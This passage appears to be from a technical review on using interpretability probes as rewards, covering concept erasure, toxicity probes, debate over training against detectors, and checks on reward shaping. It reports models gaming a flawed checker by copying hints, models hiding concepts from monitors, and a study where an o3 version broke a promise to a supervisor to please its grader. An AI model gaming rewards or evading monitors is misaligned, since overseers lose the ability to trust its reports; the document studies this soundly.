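A probe is less useful if the text already reveals the cheating. A small arithmetic experiment in 2026 trained a model with half a billion parameters to work out sums from left to right. The checker was deliberately flawed, so it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this flaw on its own. The experimenter then lengthened the sums, put the wrong result in the prompt as a hint, and included an example of copying it. Within about five training steps the model copied the hint every time, and its true accuracy fell from 64 percent to zero.

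A probe separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But comparing the answer with the hint identified every copy, and a rule based only on the size of the answer reached 0.98. The experimenter then required at least four lines of working, hoping the model would learn to disguise the copying. The model did honest arithmetic instead, and its accuracy rose from 78 to 91 percent. The experiment therefore did not test the probe on hidden cheating, where it might have been needed.

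This experiment used the probe only as a monitor, with one small model and one run of each version, so it provides little evidence about probe rewards. It does suggest trying a direct check first.

### An earlier use of concepts to shape rewards

Researchers used learned concept detectors for reward shaping before they applied them to large language models. In *State2Explanation* (2023), Das, Chernova and Kim trained a model to match situations and moves in the games Connect Four and Lunar Lander with concept-based explanations. They used this model to shape the reward, and the agents learned faster. They also used it to explain the agents' choices to people.

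Whether such a bonus is potential-based depends on how the program awards it. A bonus given simply because a move matches a useful concept is generally not potential-based, since it is never subtracted later. Faster learning does not show that a bonus is potential-based, because a bonus that changes the best policy can also speed up learning.

### What separates these cases from the failures

The Countdown probe was more accurate on held-out examples than most of these detectors, yet both models trained on its score alone got worse. One difference is that the Countdown probe's score was fixed before the model wrote its equation, whereas Prasad and colleagues' reward probes read the whole repair, including the new claim, and Xie and colleagues' probes read activations that came after the whole answer. An agent trained on either of these later readings could not earn a high score with a careful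 opening alone.

The detector's training examples also mattered. Prasad and colleagues trained theirs on Gemma's own repairs, and the successful coding probes were trained on hacks from the environment where they were used. In the biography task, a probe trained on other material missed most of the target behaviour. Training on similar examples does not guarantee success, however, since the Countdown probe failed despite being trained on the model's own attempts.

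The hallucination study and the biography task both concern false facts, but their rewards created different incentives. No part of Prasad and colleagues' reward gave credit for a false claim, whereas the biography reward gave credit for every additional fact, with the probe used to counteract that incentive. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and the probes differed too.

Also, in the hallucination study, a model that lacked the knowledge to correct an error, such as a wrong date, could still earn a good score honestly by retracting it. A model that could not solve a Countdown puzzle had no honest way to score well, but it could still write reasoning that the probe scored highly.

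## Whether training against a detector removes a concept or hides it

Suppose an engineer penalizes a coding model whenever a probe detects cheating, and by the end of training the probe detects none. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may now cheat in a way the probe misses. Three measurements help tell these outcomes apart: how often the behaviour occurs, whether the detector used in training still works, and whether a retrained detector can find the concept. A retrained detector is a new one that the researcher fits to the model's activations after training.

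| Behaviour | Detector used in training | Retrained detector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Works | Works | The model acts differently but still represents the concept |
| Falls | Fails | Works | The model acts differently and its representation has moved |
| Continues | Fails | Works | The concept is hidden from the old detector only |
| Continues | Fails | Fails | The concept is hidden from this whole type of detector |
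| Falls | Fails | Fails | The concept is gone, or is in a form this type of detector cannot read |

Which result is best depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a hiring model to ignore gender would want the result in the last row. A designer who wants a polite chatbot would usually prefer the first row, because a model needs some representation of insults to recognise them, and a monitor needs a representation to read. If a retrained detector can still find the concept, that is therefore a failure in the older research on removing attributes but a good result in most work on concept rewards.

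A retrained detector can also find information that has no effect on behaviour, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well just by memorising words. Training may also change how later layers use a representation without changing the representation much. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, left information about a text's authorship largely unchanged at the positions of the text. At the position where the model forms its answer, post-training reorganised the information and, in some models, made it harder to read.

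### An adversary at chance level

Researchers met the problem of hidden concepts years before they used probes as rewards. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks to judge the sentiment of tweets, or to tell whether a tweet mentioned another user. They wanted the networks' internal representations to carry no information about the author's race, gender or age. (The race labels were themselves estimates, based on location and wording.)

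They trained a second classifier, the adversary, to predict the protected attribute from the representation. They passed the adversary's gradient back to the main network with its sign reversed, so that the main network learned to make the adversary fail. The adversary kept learning throughout, like a probe that a designer refits at every step. Each attribute was split evenly in the data, so guessing gave 50 percent accuracy.

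In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to around 50 percent and stayed there, which suggested that the method had worked. After 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0 percent. Elazar and Goldberg then stopped training the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets. Its accuracy was 56.0 percent, and 59.7 percent on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

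| Main task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

So the training removed some of the information, more for race than for gender or age, and hid the rest from the adversary. The adversary probably missed the rest because it had to learn from a network that changed at every step, while the fresh classifier could learn from a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg found that fresh classifiers also recovered the attributes from the tweets the network was trained on, which rules out the possibility that it had cleaned only those tweets. They also found that the tweets that most reliably revealed the author's race contained rarer words, which the network had fewer chances to adjust.

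Stronger adversaries helped only partly. In the sentiment task, using five adversaries at once lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy on race to 54.8 percent, but it also lowered sentiment accuracy to 63.8 percent, from 67.4 percent with no adversary. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should trust the adversary's score during training without checking it against a separately trained classifier.

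### Why a probe can remove the wrong thing

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) traces such failures to the probes themselves. A probe learns whatever features separate its examples, often including features that are merely correlated with the concept. The paper proves that this can happen even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy.

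Suppose a network represents each person by a gender feature and a profession feature. Most people are at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a few exceptions are at (3, −1) or (−3, 1). The sign of the gender feature alone classifies everyone's gender correctly, and the nearest points are 1 unit from the boundary. The sign of the sum of the two features also classifies everyone correctly, but the nearest points are 1.41 units away. A training method that maximizes this distance, called the margin, will therefore learn the sum. Logistic regression does this in the long run on separable data.

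If an engineer then tries to remove gender by deleting the probe's direction, the profession feature becomes (profession − gender) / 2. Most people end up at (0, 0), which erases their profession. The exceptions end up at (2, −2) and (−2, 2), where gender is still visible. A profession classifier that ignored gender before the edit now depends on gender.

To test whether this matters in practice, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, then applied a method that repeatedly fits a probe for the concept and deletes the probe's direction. An ideal removal method would have left these classifiers unchanged. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the unwanted concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Whenever that concept correlated with the right answer, the classifier eventually did no better than guessing. On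 two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60 percent. Stopping the removal early to protect accuracy could leave a classifier that relied on the concept more than it had at the start.

Adversarial training has a related weakness. Kumar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it can lead to a representation that keeps the concept rather than one that removes it, because the adversary is equally accurate on both and the first separates the main task's classes more widely. In their experiments, adversarial training caused a classifier to start using the negation words it had ignored.

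They also object to Elazar and Goldberg's test, because a fresh classifier may find information that the main classifier ignores. They instead use examples where the usual correlation fails, such as contradictions without negation words. If a clean classifier gets 80 percent of these right and the classifier under test gets 60 percent, the tested classifier's "spuriousness score" is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. This score measures whether the classifier uses the concept instead of whether the concept is present, but it requires labels for both the task and the concept, and a clean classifier for comparison.

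The same flaw may explain why the Countdown model learned to write in a careful style while solving fewer puzzles.

### Exact erasure and its limit

For linear detectors, complete removal is possible. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. A linear score averaged over a class equals the score of the class's average activation, so when these activations match, every class has the same average score. Under any convex loss, which includes the usual training losses, variation around that average can only add to the expected loss.

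LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest edit that meets this condition. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes the directions that correlate with the concept, and reverses the rescaling. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The classifier had recognised men's and women's professions at different rates, and the typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

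Erasing a concept that a language model uses makes its predictions worse. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several language models. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Training therefore favors keeping a useful concept in some form, even when one detector's score is penalized.

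The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and not every measure of their performance. For example, an activation might always be 0 for harmless text, while for toxic text it is −3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The average is 0 for both, so LEACE would change nothing. But a nonlinear rule that flags every value other than 0 would detect toxicity perfectly. The activation itself also ranks toxic text above harmless text three times out of four, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out both gaps.

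Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. They suspect that no general method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation, because in the worst case a network could encrypt the information.

Deleting one probe's direction removes much less information than LEACE does. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that a new probe can still recover the information the first one used from other directions. Erasing the whole subspace prevented any linear probe from recovering it, and also showed that the models depended on it. So an engineer who deletes one direction and sees no change in behaviour has not shown that the model ignores the concept.

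### Toxicity probes in preference training

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, applied the retrained-detector test to a language model that had trained on a probe's output. They started with a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that had not yet learned to avoid toxic replies. They gave it toxic comments from an online discussion dataset, and a text classifier labelled its responses as toxic or harmless. Each probe was a logistic regression fitted to 500 examples, using layer 20 activations averaged over each response.

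In the first experiment, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. A detector picked the least and the most toxic of the five, and training made the least toxic response more probable relative to the most toxic one. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses and needs no separate reward during training. In different runs, the detector was the text classifier, one probe, or the average of ten probes. Before training, 23 percent of responses to held-out comments were toxic. The last three columns of the table give AUROC after training. Wehner and Fritz never used the held-out probes to choose pairs.

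| Detector that chose the pairs | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

In the probe runs, the model wrote fewer toxic responses without hiding toxicity from any kind of probe, as in the first row of the earlier table. General language ability, measured by prediction loss on Wikipedia text, was about the same in all three runs.

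The design makes this good result less surprising. Before training began, the probe scored the original model's responses using that model's activations. The pairs then stayed fixed, so the model could not gain anything by changing its activations. This gives the same protection as a frozen copy, so the result does not show what would happen if the probe read the model as it changed. In the hallucination study, where the reward came from a frozen copy, the probes also continued to work on the trained model.

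The text classifier's run is harder to explain, because probes got worse even though the run didn't use one. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's choices favors keeping the features the probe uses. But the text classifier's pairs also require the model to distinguish toxic responses from harmless ones, so it is unclear why only the probe's pairs should have this effect.

The retrained probes scored 0.770, but the held-out probes scored 0.866 in the same run. With enough data, a probe fitted to the new activations should do at least as well as an old one, so the activations must have contained more linear information about toxicity than the retrained probes found. The retrained probes may have had too few examples, since a model that is toxic 11 percent of the time gives only about 55 toxic responses in 500.

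Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and describe the results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 comments, so a rate of 15 percent has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The difference between 11 and 15 percent could easily be chance. Even the fall from 23 to 15 percent is only about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of responses are independent. The evidence that probes can reduce toxicity this way is therefore weaker than the evidence that the probes still worked after training.

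### Differentiating through the toxicity probe

The second experiment trained the model to imitate 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity score to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × probe score.

The method is meant to let a model learn facts from an unfiltered source without also learning the behavior found in it. The gradient passed through the probe, but the probe's weights stayed fixed. The program rotated through the probes one at a time when there were ten of them.

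| Penalty (λ = 1) | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model was toxic 22 percent of the time in this experiment, so the penalty prevented little of the increase, if any. A difference of 3 points on 100 comments could easily be due to chance. In a separate comparison with ten probes in rotation, Wehner and Fritz raised λ from 1 to 1,000, and toxicity varied between 32 and 37 percent with no steady trend, compared with 40 percent without a penalty.

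The two-term gradient explains why the penalty had so little effect. The probe read activations for the training comments, whose text the model could not change. That left only the term that moves activations for a fixed text, so the penalty did not directly reward the model for writing politer responses.

The probe used in training became slightly less accurate, and retraining it recovered the lost accuracy. Wehner and Fritz think that training mostly lowered all the scores while leaving their order intact. That would barely change AUROC, but a monitor with a fixed threshold could fail completely. For example, if toxic text scored 0.8 and harmless text 0.3 before training, and they score 0.4 and 0.1 afterwards, toxic text still ranks higher, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 no longer flags it. If someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix by refitting the probe or lowering the threshold.

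Toxicity is easy to check because it is visible in the text. Wehner and Fritz chose it as a test case for concepts such as deception, which may not be visible. They could not tell whether the preference-trained models had stopped forming toxic responses internally or still formed them and wrote something else. Other studies they cite have found that language models can learn to evade detectors when trained against them.

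The timing of the test may also matter. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slow drift in representations. If that pattern holds for concept rewards, a retrained probe could work well after a short training run and less well after a long one. Wehner and Fritz made only one pass through the data in their second experiment.

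### The argument for keeping detectors out of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known objection in a 2022 essay, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) now publishes in edited form as *AGI Ruin*. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

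Mowshowitz's "most forbidden technique" argument makes this a general rule that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the method that produced it or on the technique used to analyse that method. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes quotes both arguments and accepts them for ordinary language models, unless interpretability tools become robust enough to detect bad thoughts however the model represents them, which he thinks unlikely. He also makes an exception for designs that separate beliefs from desires.

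*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares training against a detector to natural selection. Training for ability keeps producing new bad behaviours, and training against the detector removes the ones it catches, so after many rounds the behaviours that remain are those it cannot catch. The post would still allow such training as a last step if developers evaluate the version from before that step, trust the new version no more than the old one, and publish both. Training against the detector only at the end avoids the repeated rounds that drive the selection.

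A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives a way to calculate what a developer loses by training on a detector instead of testing with it. Suppose each new model is misaligned and caught with probability p_c, misaligned and not caught with probability p_u, and otherwise fine. A developer who discards every caught model and starts again ends up with a misaligned one with probability

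p_u / (1 − p_c).

With p_c = 0.4 and p_u = 0.1, this is about 17 percent. If the developer instead trains against the detector, and a share f of the models it would have caught learn to hide the problem rather than improve, the risk becomes 0.1 + 0.4f. That is lower only if f is below about 17 percent. In general, f must be smaller than the risk that remains after testing and discarding. So the better the detector is as a test, the more reliably training must remove the problem to reduce risk further than discarding does.

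The post's author replied that this is the wrong comparison, because training changes how often a single model misbehaves and does not produce models that are either wholly aligned or wholly misaligned. The calculation also assumes that a developer can discard models. If the developer would release a caught model anyway, or patch it until the alarm stops, testing helps much less.

### The case for studying it anyway

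In February 2026, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* asked whether Goodfire, the company behind the hallucination study, was managing the risks of such training properly, as it said. One reply described Goodfire's approach as splitting the training gradient into meaningful parts and applying only some of them. Another reply argued that the training pressure would then go into whichever parts nobody understood.

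Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded to such criticism in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for what people want, and that whether internals are a worse proxy than behaviour is an open empirical question. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as a final test, since he trusts no existing lie detector. If he is right, developers have less to lose by training on it. He thinks researchers should find out what these methods do, but he does not claim that developers should use them on their most advanced models.

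Nanda worries more about regularly refitted probes than about frozen ones. A model can evade a frozen probe by moving its representation, but a new probe may still find it. Regular refitting makes this kind of evasion ineffective, so it puts pressure on the model to become hard for any probe to read. A commenter doubted this, asking why a representation that had moved once and stayed linear would stop being linear after the next refit. Nanda answered that repeated refitting puts far more pressure on the model to become unreadable to probes.

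The older experiments give each side some support. Elazar and Goldberg trained their adversary continuously. In the sentiment task, a fresh classifier's accuracy at recovering race fell from 14.5 to 6.0 points above chance. For gender, it fell only from 10.1 to 8.5. Constant refitting therefore made the concepts harder to recover, but a fresh classifier could still detect them. The networks were tiny by current standards, and they were trained with gradients passed through the adversary.

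Another commenter said that the need for a held-out detector is the central issue. If a model's behaviour looks suspicious, an investigator can check its written reasoning and then its internals, but once training has used the internals, the investigator has nothing else to check. Nanda replied that internals can be examined in more than one way. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

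The same commenter also feared that a developer with a method that seems to stop cheating would probably use it unless someone had already shown that it hides the cheating. Nanda thinks outsiders could easily make such a demonstration, and that early adoption is unlikely because large training systems are hard to change. Others in the discussion disagreed about how hard such changes are, and one estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days.

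*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts Yudkowsky's point but argues that methods differ in how much misbehaviour they remove for each bit of interpretability they lose. Suppose 16 of 32 attempts are cheats and the probe misses one cheat in 20. The unflagged attempts would include 16 honest ones and, on average, 0.8 cheats, so about 95 percent of what training reinforces would be honest. This is a good argument about the start of training, but if the missed cheats earn more task reward than honest work, their share will keep growing after the detected ones have disappeared.

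*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* proposes a less strict rule than Mowshowitz's. A developer may train on any measure, including one based on internals, as long as other measures uncorrelated with it remain. It is hard to know which measures are uncorrelated. Wehner and Fritz's probes had quite different weights, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 (1 means the same direction). But they all learned from the same text classifier's labels, so they could all share its mistakes.

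## How to check whether a trained agent's objective has moved

A working probe shows that a network still represents a concept, but not whether the agent still pursues the task its designer set. To check whether the objective has moved, the designer can examine the reward before training, the agent's progress during training, and its behaviour afterwards. The checks on the reward come first because they take little effort and can rule out a bad design early.

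### Comparing two paths to the same state

A potential-based reward has the same discounted total on any two paths with the same start, end and length. In the four-state example, an agent can get from A to K in two moves by waiting at A first (A–A–K) or by going to K and staying there (A–K–K).

| Path | Score added directly | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| A–A–K | 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162 |
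| A–K–K | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38 | 0.18 + 0.9 × (−0.02) = 0.162 |

The additive bonus fails this test. One unequal pair of paths is enough to prove that a reward is not potential-based, but finding one equal pair proves little. Jenner and colleagues show that comparing all pairs of two-move paths is enough if any two moves out of a state can lead to a common state one move later. Without this condition, the test may have nothing to compare. For example, if an agent on a line can only move outward from the centre, paths to the left and right never meet, so every reward passes, even a bonus for going right that changes the best policy.

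The same problem arises when an episode ends at the goal G or the decoy D, because no state follows either one. The designer can add a single "finished" state after every ending, give no reward for reaching it, and compare K–G–finished with K–D–finished. If G and D both have a potential of zero, each path earns −0.2. If the designer forgot to reset D's potential from 1.0, the second path earns 0.7, and the difference reveals the mistake.

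A language model only adds to its text, so two different answers never become the same text and can be compared only because they finish in the same end state. Without discounting, their lengths don't matter either, so the test is whether the added rewards sum to the same total for every answer to the same prompt. A designer can run this test on the log of a short trial. It also exposes programming errors, such as using one version of the detector to score the state the model enters and another to score the state it leaves.

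### Solving a small version with and without the added reward

A reward can fail the path test and still leave the best policy for a particular task unchanged, as the additive bonus did at a weight of 0.25. If the problem is small enough, the designer can compute the optimal actions in every state, including ties, with and without the added reward and compare them. At a weight of 1, the best action at K changes from exiting to staying, but the best action at A is still to go to K, so checking only the starting state would miss the change.

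The result holds only for the environment the designer solved. Suppose the exit to G later fails 40 percent of the time and ends the episode with no reward. G's expected reward is then 0.6, which is still higher than D's task reward of 0.5. But with the bonus at a weight of 0.25, D's total is 0.75 and it becomes the best choice. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, with two rewards on a three-by-three grid that have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy under one of them accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from squares with a penalty of 4. A designer should therefore also solve versions with slips, blocked exits and longer episodes.

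When the problem is too large to solve, the designer can write an exploiting policy by hand and compare its score with that of a policy that does the intended task, though this tests only the exploits that someone thinks of. Before training any agent, Osei ran two simple programs on 20 random layouts of the cleaning grid. One covered any dirt it stood on and averaged 24.0 on the sensor's measure, with no deliveries. The other took dirt to the bin and averaged 23.9, with 3.6 deliveries. The comparison showed that the sensor's reward did not favor delivering dirt over covering it.

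### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing two reward functions number by number is misleading, because shaping can change every number without changing the optimal policies. EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, first converts each reward into a canonical form, a standard version shared by all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping. It replaces R(s, a, s′) with

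R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term, and the average subtracts the same amount. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which runs from 0 to 1.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use a canonical form that takes account of which moves the environment allows. The designer picks any fixed policy and computes its value V under the reward in question. The canonical reward for an action is the average of

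R − V(s) + γV(s′),

which is how much better that action is than following the fixed policy. In the four-state example, let the fixed policy go from A to K and then to G.

| Action | Task reward alone | With potential-based reward | With scores added at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at A | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Go from A to K | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at K | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Exit to G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
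| Exit to D | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

The shaping has disappeared from the middle column. In the last column, staying and exiting to D are now better than exiting to G. STARC then divides each column by its overall size, so doubling a reward makes no difference, and measures how far apart the columns are. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the potential-based version is at distance 0 from the task reward and the additive version is at 1.96, where 2 would mean exactly opposite rewards. At a weight of 0.25, the additive version is still at distance 0.18 even though its best policy is the same as the task reward's, because a distance of zero requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order, including the bad ones.

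In whole-answer training, the canonical form is each answer's reward minus the average reward for its prompt. The engineer can estimate it from a batch of sampled answers.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Regret here means the task return someone could lose by using the other reward to choose between policies. EPIC has a weaker guarantee, and it can give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies the same way. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in random problems with 32 states, one version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

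The distance between two rewards can be misleadingly small if the sample of moves used to compute it rarely reaches the places where they differ. Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except for a higher reward near a spot that agents rarely visited. On moves from a random policy, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from preference comparisons. Yet agents trained on Mirage did much worse, with an average return of −30.4 against −5.6 for the learned reward. Adding an expert's moves to the sample raised Mirage's distance to 0.397. The same problem can arise with a concept detector that overrates one rare kind of text, because a sample from the untrained model may contain none of that text.

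EPIC also evaluates rewards on moves between randomly combined states, many of them impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on these moves because they lie outside its training data. A concept detector would have the same weakness. STARC can sample real moves instead, but its estimates may be noisy. In Reacher, a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and a shaped version of itself, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still put four alternative rewards in the expected order, so they could help a designer choose between candidate concept rewards but could not establish that one is safe.

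### Tracking the score, the task and the visits

During training, the designer needs a measure of task performance that does not depend on the detector, such as a checking program or human grades on a sample of answers. Osei's unpenalized and penalized robots scored the same on the sensor's measure. The difference between them showed only in the count of deliveries, which neither robot received as a reward.

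If the detector is calibrated, its average score should stay close to the share of answers that have the concept. A gap between the two can be a warning sign before the task measure has clearly fallen. In the first Countdown run, the probe's average rose by 0.28 relative to the checker's in 40 steps, while the checker's average fell by only 0.04.

The designer should also log how much time the agent spends where the detector gives high scores. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe behaviour by its occupancy measure, the discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state:

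η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s and takes a at time t).

The expected return is the sum of each occupancy times its reward, so the total concept reward can grow because the scores rise or because the agent visits scored states more often. An agent that goes from A through K to G has an occupancy of 0.9 at K, while an agent that stays at K forever has 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9. The detector gives K the same 0.2 on every visit, so a log of average scores at K would look the same for both agents. For a language model, the designer can count reasoning steps and measure the length of high-scoring passages.

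### Setting a stopping rule

Karwowski and colleagues also used occupancies to decide when to stop training. They optimized imperfect rewards with increasing pressure in grids, trees and random problems, and the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. For their stopping rule, they treat rewards as directions in the space of occupancies and assume a limit on the angle between the training reward and the true one. If that angle is at most 30 degrees, any change in behaviour less than 60 degrees from the training reward's direction also raises the true return. Training stops once the available improvements fall outside that range.

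The rule provably avoids the fall in true return, but it may stop while that return could still grow. For a language model, nobody knows the angle or can list the occupancy of every possible text.

A practical rule is for the designer to decide before training how many answers to check, how often to check them, and how large a drop in accuracy ends the run. With 400 checked answers per version and accuracy near 55 percent, the difference in accuracy between two versions of the agent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A drop therefore has to reach about 7 points, or two standard errors, to stand out clearly from sampling noise. Detecting a drop of 3 points with the same confidence takes about 2,200 answers per version.

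Frequent checks also raise false alarms. Chance alone produces a fall of at least two standard errors in about 2 percent of comparisons, so 20 independent checks would give at least one false alarm more than a third of the time. Requiring two such falls in a row, on fresh answers each time, makes false alarms much rarer. The program should save the agent at every check so that the designer can go back to a better version. That version needs a new test, because the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

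The optimum may have changed even if a check raises no alarm. Early in training, the task and the detector may reward the same improvements, and the agent may not yet have reached the point where they conflict.

### Comparing the agent with a control

After training, the designer compares the agent with a control that had the same starting weights, data and number of updates but no concept reward. The designer uses the same test for both and measures only task return. A single run of each is rarely enough. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference in average return still has a standard error of about 1.3 points after five runs of each.

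If the agent earns a lower task return than the control, that suggests the concept reward did harm, but the cause may be noisier updates rather than a different optimum. The designer can test this by training a third agent on the same scores shuffled among the answers to each prompt, which keeps the size of the bonus but removes its information. If this agent does equally badly, noise is the more likely cause.

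A higher task return is also ambiguous, because a concept reward can speed up early learning and still lead to a worse final policy. If the control starts behind but overtakes in a longer run, the concept reward has probably changed the policy that training approaches. When there is no task reward, as in the hallucination study, this control is impossible and the designer has to rely on outside graders.

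The designer next applies the held-out and retrained detectors to both agents. If the training detector's score has risen much more than the held-out detectors' scores, the agent has probably learned to exploit that detector's particular errors. A retrained detector shows whether the concept is still readable. Only the task return would expose the agent that stays at K forever, because accurate detectors would all give K the same score.

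### Removing the concept reward

The designer can then remove the concept reward and continue training both agents on the task reward. If the first agent gives up a habit that the control never had, and its task return rises to the control's level, the concept reward was probably keeping it from the better policy.

If nothing changes, the agent's behaviour may already be the best available, or the agent may no longer try anything else. An agent that exits K only once in a million visits would probably never exit in 10,000 episodes of 40 steps. The designer should repeat the test while sometimes forcing the agent to try other actions. If the agent then switches to a better policy, the first test showed no change because the agent had stopped trying alternatives.

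### What the agent pursues in new situations

Two objectives can produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour later. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that has learned a user's favourite of three destinations but ranks the other two in the wrong order. The agent goes to the favourite and appears to have learned the right goal, but if that destination closes, it goes to the user's last choice. For a concept reward, a designer can test for this by building cases in which the detector gives a low score to the best answer and a high score to a worse one.

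A language model may also have learned to do whatever it thinks will earn reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that they did not simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model may disbelieve the statement, or recognise a test and choose what it thinks the testers want.

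Instead, they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is the gap

rate of the style when the grader wants it − rate when users want it.

The opposing preferences are necessary. In early trials with one party at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

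Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run, while gaps between other parties changed little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. The documents gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposite preferences about honesty.

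| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because its training had been the least effective. The researchers also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had taught them to cheat on coding tasks. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

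The rise over training comes from a single run. A zero gap is hard to interpret because the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs. The documents for one party may also be more convincing than those for another, which could distort the gap measured for one version of the model but can't easily explain a change between two versions tested with the same documents. The researchers advise developers to test versions during training, not only after deployment.

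They did not test a concept reward. An experiment that did would have to meet the same three requirements: change only the belief about what earns reward, change it deeply enough to affect behaviour, and set it against another party's wishes. The documents would also have to describe something the model can recognise. A capable model probably already has some idea of users, developers and graders, but a linear probe on one of its layers is much less familiar. The half-billion-parameter Countdown model may not represent any of them well enough.

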